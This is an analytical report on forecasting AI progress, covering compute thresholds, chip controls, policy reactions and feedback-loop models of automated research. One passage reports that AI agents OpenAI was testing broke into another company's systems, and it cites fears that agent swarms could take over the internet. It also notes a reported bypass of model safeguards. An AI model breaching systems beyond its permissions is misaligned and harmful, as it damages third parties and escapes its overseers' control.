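"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 16,000. The threshold is about 750 H100s, in one data centre or several linked ones.

Many experiments need no more than 750 H100s. Eight would have been enough for about half of Barnett's innovations, though he projects that a typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000. Running 750 H100s for 90 days at 40 percent of their top speed would provide only about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a fortieth of a leading training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule should therefore restrict large training runs well before it restricts the search for new algorithms.

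Early reports fit this. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One source blamed the delay partly on American safeguards against distillation and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) adds that Tencent's next model will be late and that Alibaba will train its next model on Chinese chips.

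Moonshot's estimate is a conditional forecast, and its condition may not be met, since the rule allows for licences and small amounts of computing. Doubling the time between releases also doesn't necessarily halve the rate of progress, because each release may be a bigger improvement.

Z.AI's experience suggests that both feedback loops can operate in one company. While its large model was delayed, the company released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. Z.AI says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. GLM-5.4 came out four days after the new rule took effect, so the rule is very unlikely to have prompted the design, though earlier shortages may have.

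Chinese chips are unlikely to replace the missing American ones soon. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the computing capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. They used cooling equipment visible in satellite images to estimate how much power the computers could draw, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing capacity.

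Comparing one pair of sites is a poor way to compare two countries, but broader estimates are similar. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US has a nine-to-one advantage in AI compute. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. Changing suppliers also takes time. SemiAnalysis reports in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that using Huawei chips delayed the training of one of DeepSeek's models.

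Effective compute at the frontier has been growing over tenfold a year, so a ninefold gap in compute corresponds to a little less than a year of progress. That roughly agrees with *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which notes that cheaper open models have often matched expensive closed ones in less than a year. The agreement may be partly luck, since labs don't put a whole country's chips into one model, and followers can learn from a leader's papers and outputs.

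The gap could matter more as AI systems take over research. Parrack argues that more compute would then mean more AI researchers as well as more experiments in parallel. In the period Barnett studied, people could think of new algorithms without chips, so a country with few chips and many good scientists could still compete. If AI systems do most of the thinking, a country short of chips would also be short of researchers.

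### How better algorithms weaken compute thresholds

Algorithmic progress also changes what the rules achieve. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, roughly as Ho and colleagues estimated, and the EU AI Act's systemic-risk threshold stays at 10²⁵ FLOP, the same performance will take a third as much compute each year. Models trained below the threshold could then eventually match earlier models that were above it.

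| Years from now | Compute needed for the capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today | Effective compute of a model just under the threshold, measured by today's methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²² FLOP | 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, after three years a developer could stay just under the compute threshold with a model that would take 27 times that much compute by today's methods. To keep covering the same capability, regulators would have to lower the threshold to a third of its level each year. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, Epoch AI's best guess for all stages of training, they would have to lower it to a tenth each year.

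Better hardware also makes training cheaper. With hardware improving 1.3-fold a year and algorithms threefold, the cost of training a model to a given capability falls 3.9-fold a year. Matching a $30 million training run would cost about $500,000 after three years, so many more developers could afford it.

A legal cap on training compute may last longer than a threshold that only triggers extra duties, because the cap can slow the algorithmic progress that weakens it. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and governments ban training runs above 10²⁴. Efficiency has to improve 100-fold before anyone can reach the capability legally. At threefold a year, that takes

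ln(100) / ln(3) ≈ 4.2 years.

If the cap slows algorithmic gains to twofold a year, it will take 6.6 years to fail. A forecaster who assumed the cap had no effect on algorithmic progress would expect it to fail more than two years earlier than that.

Limits on chips could plausibly slow algorithmic progress, because they rule out the gains that appear only in larger training runs. Forethought's estimate for training runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP implies algorithmic progress of about 1.9-fold a year, but nobody knows whether a cap would have the same effect at a million times that scale.

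It also means the table may overstate how fast a threshold weakens. The threefold figure comes from years when training runs were growing, and a method that saves a lot of compute at 10²⁷ FLOP may save little at 10²⁴. But if a threshold only triggers extra duties, the large runs can continue, and smaller developers can distil the resulting models.

How much this matters depends on what the rule is meant to prevent. Fogelson and colleagues compare developers on a fixed budget with leading labs whose spending keeps growing exponentially. The difference in their scores eventually disappears on measures with a maximum, such as 100 percent on a test, but the leading labs may stay ahead permanently on measures without one.

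A developer can be catching up with the leader by one measure and falling behind by another. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. Suppose two developers both start with an error rate of 20 percent. One has a fixed budget, so its effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year, while the leader also triples its spending every year. After four years, their error rates are about 8.7 and 4.4 percent. After 20 years, they are about 0.3 and 0.01 percent. The difference shrinks from 4.3 percentage points to 0.3, but the developer on a fixed budget goes from making twice as many errors as the leader to making 30 times as many.

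Some rules are meant to keep a particular ability, such as help with making a known poison, out of most people's hands. For that purpose, a model with the 0.3 percent error rate is already too capable, and a fixed threshold will fail. If regulators worry instead that one company could overpower everyone else's defences, the leader's relative advantage matters more, and they could let the threshold rise with the largest training runs.

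## How do AI advances, incidents and forecasts change policy?

Governments and voters react to AI, and in 2026 they did so often, sometimes within days. Yet many forecasters hold policy fixed, for example by assuming that governments won't deliberately slow AI down.

New AI capabilities, harmful incidents and forecasts can all prompt policymakers to act. Some try to restrain developers, which creates a balancing loop because progress leads to efforts to slow it. Others worry that a rival country will get ahead, so they offer developers money, permits or lighter rules. The rival may then do the same, which creates a reinforcing loop.

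### Restraint and rivalry

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He said AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also cited the July incident, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

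A capability, an incident and a forecast therefore all contributed to one decision. The evidence for this is fairly good because the chief executive who made the decision gave his reasons publicly, although he may have left some out.

The White House's response to the same period of safety failures restrained AI companies much less. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight but relies on the companies to police themselves. The same day, President Trump promised not to "stifle" the technology. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as Washington's response to the failures and says Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy.

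Rivalry also limits how much restraint Amodei wants. In a second essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a pause, partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. A forecaster who correctly predicts an incident could still get the direction of the response wrong.

The Los Angeles Times reported in November that California had sued OpenAI over the July incident.

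### The proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, and none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would create a balancing feedback loop by letting the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

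Pressure on Congress began before the July incident. The incident probably added to it, though the main evidence for that is the timing. In June, Anthropic had published its own legislative proposal and promised it substantial financial backing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei justified binding rules by pointing to a new capability, saying that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had shown that leading models pose real risks to cybersecurity.

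Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would apply from July 2028, leaving time for about six consecutive three-month training runs before then.

### The backlash against data centres

Local politics has moved faster. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

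Opposition to data centres had been growing all year. Data Center Watch, a group that tracks it, counted at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion that local opponents had blocked or delayed between January and March (*Q1 2026*, 2026). That was roughly as much as in all of 2025. State legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban.

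The group's second-quarter count was lower, at 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) estimates that $64 billion in investment was halted in the third quarter. Her estimate may not cover the same things as the other two figures, so it is hard to infer a trend from the three.

The votes show that people oppose data centres, but not that advances in AI caused the opposition. Opponents cite utility bills, water use and air pollution, all of which could also lead a town to oppose a factory. Amodei thinks the hostility largely expresses broader economic anxieties about AI. If he is right, opposition will probably grow as AI gets better at people's jobs, even if new data centres use less water. If the opponents' stated reasons are the real ones, developers could weaken the opposition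 by paying for power lines and water supplies.

The dollar totals also overstate the loss of compute. A delayed project may still open, and a developer turned away by one town can try another. Uko (2026), in *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*, reports that investment kept rising. The article also quotes Trump's remark that opposing communities "want to end up being backwards and poor", so the president disagrees with many towns about these projects.

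Some governments now restrict data centres before anyone has proposed a specific project, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). New York has launched a statewide moratorium on new hyperscale (very large) data centres, and Cleveland has paused new standalone ones. These officials are responding to what they expect developers to build, so their policy can take effect before construction starts.

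### Anthropic's training delay

Companies sometimes choose to restrain their own AI development, which can affect progress in the same way as government policy. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei had presented the announcement as a sequel to his September call for a slowdown.

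Amodei said the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment (how reliably the model acts as its developers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as adding that no incident prompted the delay. The July incident had helped persuade him that AI should slow down in general, so it may have contributed indirectly, but that is an inference.

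The six-week delay will probably have little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median postponement of 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7 percent of the delay, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic is continuing its research in the meantime, so the training run that starts in January can use better methods.

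Amodei calls the same six weeks "very substantial", because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since six weeks could erase much of one company's lead while hardly changing the date when some company reaches a given capability.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make AI more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated how much such waits would delay the automation of AI research and of office work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

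| Wait before each new model can help with AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

A two-week wait has a much larger effect than the six-week delay because it applies to every new model. Each model helps build the next, so the lost time adds up. The total is still modest because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

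These estimates all come from one simulation model, and its makers want a far longer slowdown than Amodei does. Lifland also generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Sarma and colleagues give Moore's law as an example of this reflexivity. It began as Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. The semiconductor industry used it as a baseline for its technology roadmaps, and companies then invested enough to keep pace because they expected their competitors to do so. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

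A forecast can also prompt policies that prevent the outcome it predicts. In March 2020, *Impact of Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions (NPIs) to Reduce COVID-19 Mortality and Healthcare Demand*, by Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London, projected about 510,000 deaths in Britain if neither the government nor the public changed its behaviour. A week later the government announced a lockdown, a decision the projection was only one influence on, and the first wave killed far fewer people. The lower death toll didn't prove the projection wrong, because behaviour had changed. A forecaster who publishes a date for AGI without stating any conditions can't use that defence if the date turns out to be wrong.

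Sarma and colleagues think optimistic AI forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. Either kind can provoke regulation with unintended effects. Forecasters and labs also share social networks and incentives, so they may make the same mistakes and take their agreement as confirmation.

They don't measure how strong any of these effects are for AI. They also say decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because a bare probability doesn't show how their choices would change the outcome. A forecast that officials ignore can't change policy, although investors may still act on it.

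### The Lucas critique

A policy change can make a forecast fail even if nobody reads the forecast. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas explained that a relation estimated under one policy may fail under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. This is known as the Lucas critique. For example, economists had noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. A government that accepts more inflation to reduce unemployment will lose the gain in jobs if inflation stays high, because workers and firms come to expect it and set wages and prices accordingly.

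Suppose developers have built 90 of every 100 data centres they announced, in years when few towns objected. Towns then start imposing moratoria, so developers announce each project in three places and build it in one that gives permission. They now make 300 announcements and still build 90 data centres. A forecaster who applies the old 90 percent rate will expect 270, three times the actual number. One who counts the 210 cancellations as lost data centres will forecast too low, since developers are building as many as before.

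Lucas proposed modelling people's aims and expectations, which he thought would change less than their behaviour. A forecaster following this approach would model how a developer chooses where to build instead of assuming a constant completion rate. Some relations, such as the formula linking training compute to parameters and tokens, don't need this treatment because they hold regardless of the law.

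### When a forecast is stable

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied predictions that change the outcomes they are about. In one of their examples, a bank expects a borrower to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

They write θ for a prediction rule and D(θ) for the distribution of outcomes once people have acted on its predictions. A rule θ* is "performatively stable" if no other rule would predict the outcomes that θ* produces with a smaller average error:

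θ* = argmin_θ E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ*).

ℓ(Z; θ) is the error that rule θ makes on outcome Z. A stable forecast is therefore still the best one after people have reacted to it, and the forecaster has no reason to revise it. It isn't necessarily the most accurate forecast available, because a different rule might produce outcomes that are easier to predict. Nor is it necessarily good for anyone. A bank could be right about all the borrowers it has driven into default.

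Suppose an AI capability would arrive in 6 years without government intervention. For every year by which the published forecast falls short of 10, governments delay the capability by half a year. If the forecast is f years, the capability arrives in

6 + 0.5 × (10 − f) = 11 − 0.5f years.

A forecast of 6 years would have been right if nobody had reacted, but publishing it changes the actual time to 8 years. Publishing a forecast of 8 years changes the actual time to 7, because governments relax. The stable forecast is about 7.3 years, because the actual time still matches it after it is published (11 − 0.5 × 7.33 ≈ 7.33).

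The table shows what happens if the forecaster keeps publishing the latest answer. In the second row, governments react three times as strongly, adding a delay of 1.5 years for every year the forecast is below 10.

| Delay per year of shortfall | First forecast | Answer after 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Stable forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 years | 6 | 8 | 7 | 7.5 | 7.25 | 7.33 |
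| 1.5 years | 8 | 9 | 7.5 | 9.75 | 6.4 | 8.4 |

The revisions converge on the stable forecast with the weaker reaction, but with the stronger one they swing further and further from it, even though the first guess was close. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated revision reaches a stable rule if outcomes respond weakly enough to predictions and the error measure meets certain mathematical conditions. In this example, the response is weak enough if changing the forecast by a year changes the outcome by less than a year.

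A bank can learn from new borrowers every month, but AI forecasters have to estimate governments' reaction in advance because AGI will arrive for the first time only once. Even a rough estimate can be useful. If the delay in the example were anywhere from 0.25 to 1 year per year of shortfall, the stable forecast would be between 6.8 and 8 years, which is later than the 6 years a forecaster would give by ignoring governments.

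### Did AI 2027 influence anyone?

In May 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. The interview doesn't show that the scenario changed a policy.

The AI Futures Project wants to influence policy. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group had proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040. Lifland points out that the group had written about waiting periods before Amodei recommended one. Amodei may have taken the idea from the group, but the order of events isn't enough to establish that.

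Amodei's prediction about swarms of AI agents is the clearest case of a forecast affecting a lab, because he gave it as part of his reason for slowing down.

### Is policy too slow to matter?

Amodei warns that AI could go from a toy to the equivalent of a country full of geniuses in the several years that Congress can take to act. This difference in speed might seem to justify leaving policy out of AI forecasts.

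But officials can act within days if they already have the legal power. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to The Next Web (2026), this was three days after Fable 5 launched. The government used its export control powers and cited a reported way to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which customers were foreign nationals, so it switched off both models for everyone.

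It is less clear why the government acted. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. It also quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, who blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering". Amodei had published his essay on AI policy two days before the order, but LeCun was giving an opinion, and the concerns reported by the Journal would be a more direct cause.

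The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to address security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models. OpenAI had also limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

This shows that policy can change quickly, but not that quick changes have a large effect on AI progress. Customers lost access to the two models for less than three weeks. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it may have slowed some research, but it didn't ban training.

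Slow laws can have a larger effect if the capability is far enough away. Suppose a law takes two years to pass and then slows progress by a third, so that the remaining work takes 1.5 times as long. A capability that is one year away arrives on time. One that is three years away arrives after

2 + 1 × 1.5 = 3.5 years,

and one that is ten years away arrives after

2 + 8 × 1.5 = 14 years.

The objection is therefore strongest for someone who is confident that a capability is a year away. If they think it could take anywhere from one to ten years, ignoring the law would leave the early end of that range unchanged but make the late end four years too early.

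Companies may also act before a law passes. Amodei describes Anthropic's recent measures as first steps towards following the rules he wants Congress to adopt.

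## When do feedback loops speed up progress, and when do they fade?

Better AI helps researchers build still better AI, which can speed up progress, but new ideas also tend to get harder to find. If that difficulty grows faster than AI's help with research, each improvement takes longer than the last. Economists have worked out how strong a feedback loop must be to overcome this, and are now trying to measure whether the loops in AI research are that strong.

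### Jones's research equation

Most of this work starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research improves technology. Applied to AI, it is

Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

A is algorithmic efficiency, and Ȧ ("A-dot") is how much it improves per year. L is research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. The larger β is, the faster ideas get harder to find as A rises.

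The exponents λ and 1 − β are elasticities, meaning the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent and the others stay fixed. If λ is 0.5, then 1 percent more researchers produce 0.5 percent more improvement per year. If β is also 0.5, starting with algorithms that are 1 percent more efficient raises the yearly improvement by 0.5 percent.

If the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ/A, is proportional to the square root of L/A, where L is the number of researchers, growth slows as algorithms improve unless L rises as fast as A. Once algorithms are four times as efficient, the same researchers improve them at half the old percentage rate, and a lab needs four times as many researchers to restore it. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the elasticity of Ȧ with respect to A is well below 1, so steady progress has needed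 ever more research.

### Adding up the loops

AI that helps with research creates another path from A back to Ȧ. More efficient algorithms produce more capable AI, which speeds up the search for better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop, and its strength is the product of the elasticities along it.

Suppose making algorithms 1 percent more efficient makes AI 2 percent more capable, and making AI 1 percent more capable raises the yearly improvement in algorithms by 0.3 percent. The core loop then has a strength of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Adding the direct effect of A on Ȧ, which was 0.5, gives a total elasticity of

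0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.1.

If A rises by 1 percent, Ȧ now rises by 1.1 percent, so the growth rate Ȧ/A rises by about 0.1 percent. This happens even if the lab adds no researchers or chips, so Cunningham and colleagues call it a self-sustaining acceleration. If the total were below 1, the growth rate would fall as A rose, and if it were exactly 1, the growth rate would stay constant.

The table shows how much the total matters, assuming the first doubling of A takes 12 months. Each later doubling takes 2^(1 − total) times as long as the one before.

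| Total elasticity | Length of the fifth doubling | Time for all five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48 months | 11.2 years |
| 0.9 | 16 months | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 5 years |
| 1.1 | 9 months | 4.4 years |
| 1.5 | 3 months | 2.8 years |

In the long run, the feedback fades if the total is 0.9 and explodes if it is 1.1. But the time needed for five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, differs by less than a year and a half between the two. A forecaster looking only a few years ahead should therefore care less about whether the total is above 1 than about how far it is from 1.

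A total below 1 also doesn't mean progress has been slow. Labs have kept adding researchers and chips, and the total elasticity only determines what would happen if they stopped.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

To compare this condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues combine researchers, experiments and AI assistance into a single quantity, research effort. They then rearrange the condition so that three numbers have to multiply to more than 1:

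- the return to research
- the percentage by which more capable AI raises research effort
- the percentage by which more efficient algorithms raise capability.

The return to research is λ/β, with research effort in place of labour. Forecasters can't observe λ or β directly, but they can infer the ratio from past growth. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, the growth in effort must have offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The ratio is then the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both growth rates to be threefold a year, so the return is ln(3)/ln(3) = 1.

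The threefold figure for efficiency is Ho and colleagues' estimate for 2012 to 2023. The figure for effort is a rough average, based on staff numbers at leading labs and the world's stock of AI chips. A proper average would weight each input by what labs spend on it, but they don't publish that spending. Effort may also have grown faster recently, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

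To measure capability, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate an elasticity of 6.5, so ten times as much training compute raises a model's score by about 15 points (6.5 × ln 10). They assume that more efficient algorithms have the same effect as more compute, but this may not hold if some algorithms help only in large training runs (see "How do data and algorithms depend on each other?").

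The remaining number is how much one more ECI point adds to research effort. For an acceleration, it has to exceed

1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15,

or about 15 percent. One point is the difference between two consecutive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, that comes to

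ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.09,

or about 9 percent per point. The three numbers then multiply to 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56, a little over half of what a self-sustaining acceleration requires.

The fourfold gain is probably the weakest of these estimates. Engineers estimated their own gains, and Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is very likely too high. In another survey they cite, technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold. The fourfold figure also comes from Anthropic's report on a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Even if engineers did become four times as fast, research effort would rise less than fourfold, because research also needs chips.

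Changing one assumption at a time can move the result to either side of the threshold.

| Assumption | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point | Estimated gain per point | Strength of the loop (1 or more needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' estimate | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| AI makes engineers only twice as productive | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |
| Staff time makes up a third of research effort | 15% | 3% | 0.19 |
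| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 15% | 17% | 1.13 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% | 9% | 1.18 |

The row with tenfold growth uses Epoch AI's best guess for all stages of training. It probably overstates the feedback loop because it combines a recent rate of progress with an older rate of growth in research effort. The row about the last 8 points is harder to dismiss, because an average over 16 points hides any recent change and AI coding tools have improved greatly since early 2025.

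Other evidence also suggests the loop is getting stronger. Anthropic compared its models' choices about what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview's choices beat the humans' 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for the models Anthropic released in 2025. The company also reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, but an increase that large is probably still meaningful.

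An experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, provides contrary evidence. METR asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent of speedup, and its returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run on one narrow problem, but they show how AI could make research much faster for a while without producing a lasting acceleration.

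### Loops that run through data and money

The discussion so far has treated only algorithmic efficiency as building up over time, but data and chips do too, and each of the three can help the others grow. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies networks like this, including feedback between different fields of research and an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research.

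With several stocks, the elasticities form a table, or matrix. In an invented example with algorithms and data, each entry is the percentage by which yearly additions to one stock rise when that stock or the other is 1 percent larger.

| | 1% better algorithms | 1% more data |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly addition to algorithms | +0.5% | +0.7% |
| Yearly addition to data | +0.7% | +0.2% |

A forecaster who studied algorithms alone would find an elasticity of 0.5 and expect progress to fade. One who studied data alone would find 0.2 and expect the same. But suppose algorithms improve by 1 percent and data by 0.81 percent. The yearly addition to algorithms then rises by

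0.5 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.81 ≈ 1.07 percent,

and the addition to data rises by

0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.81 ≈ 0.86 percent.

Both results are 1.07 times the increase that produced them. This factor is the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, and it determines whether growth accelerates, as the total elasticity did for a single stock. Because it is above 1, growth in algorithms and data accelerates, although neither would accelerate alone.

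Now suppose a new rule cuts the effect of algorithms on data growth from 0.7 to 0.35, for example by restricting how labs train on model outputs. The dominant eigenvalue falls to about 0.87, and the growth rates decline.

A much weaker rule would have ended the acceleration. With two stocks, the eigenvalue is above 1 only if the product of the two cross-effects is greater than the product of the amounts by which each stock's effect on itself falls short of 1. Those shortfalls are 0.5 for algorithms and 0.8 for data, so the product of the cross-effects has to exceed 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. It started at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so cutting one cross-effect by 19 percent would have been enough. A rule about data can therefore determine whether algorithms accelerate, but only if the system is close to the threshold. If both cross-effects were 1.5, halving one would still leave a strong acceleration.

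In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, growth becomes explosive within six years if AI fully automates software research and 5 percent of the work in other fields. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result as long as automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

Including money in the feedback loop makes the condition much harder to test. Cunningham and colleagues list five more elasticities that someone would have to estimate, including how much a more capable AI raises economic output. Labs' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors fund most of the labs' spending because they expect much more revenue later. The economic loop therefore depends partly on expectations, which can change faster than output.

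### Bottlenecks in labour, compute and data

The elasticities can also fall while progress continues. Suppose people do a tenth of the work in AI research because AI can't do it. Even if AI did the other nine tenths instantly, research would be at most ten times as fast. Further improvements in AI would then not speed up research until AI could do some of the remaining tasks.

Tadepalli says that to avoid this, AI has to take over more kinds of research task, which he calls capability, and do more work with each chip, which he calls efficiency. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans slow the whole process. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing power.

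His model therefore produces a lasting acceleration only if the returns from capability and efficiency are both above 1. He estimates 3.45 for capability, based on the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete, well above the 1.07 for efficiency mentioned earlier. Both estimates are very uncertain. When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, progress accelerated in 49 percent of the draws. He chose the ranges to span the published evidence, so he says this figure isn't the probability of an acceleration. Efficiency was weaker than capability in 80 percent of the draws.

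Tadepalli's result is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' 0.56, although it looks more favourable to acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI helps research now, when people still do much of the work, while Tadepalli asks what would happen eventually, as the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero.

His model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, but they would also need chips for experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily research labour can replace those chips, and economists disagree about its value. Suppose chips and labour start out equally important, and a lab then gets 100 times as much research labour with the same chips. If σ is 2, its research effort rises about 30-fold, because good planning can replace many experiments. If σ is 0.5, its research effort almost doubles, and no amount of extra labour could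 more than double it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over that time. The more easily labs can replace people with chips, the more compute per employee they should have bought in response. They estimated σ at 2.58, which suggests that labs can easily replace people with chips.

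They then accounted for the growing size of leading models. If useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the leading models, the relevant quantity is the number of such experiments a lab can afford, and each one had become more expensive. On that assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

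If σ is below 1, software progress could accelerate without more chips only if ideas got easier to find as algorithms improved. Progress would then keep speeding up even with a fixed team of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. So acceleration without more chips is possible in one version of their analysis but nearly ruled out in the other.

The data can't settle which version is right, partly because there are only 27 observations, one per lab and year. Whitfill and Wu also had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of large experiments a lab can run is the same every year. The estimate near zero is therefore meant to measure how labs respond to changes in a number that is constant in the data.

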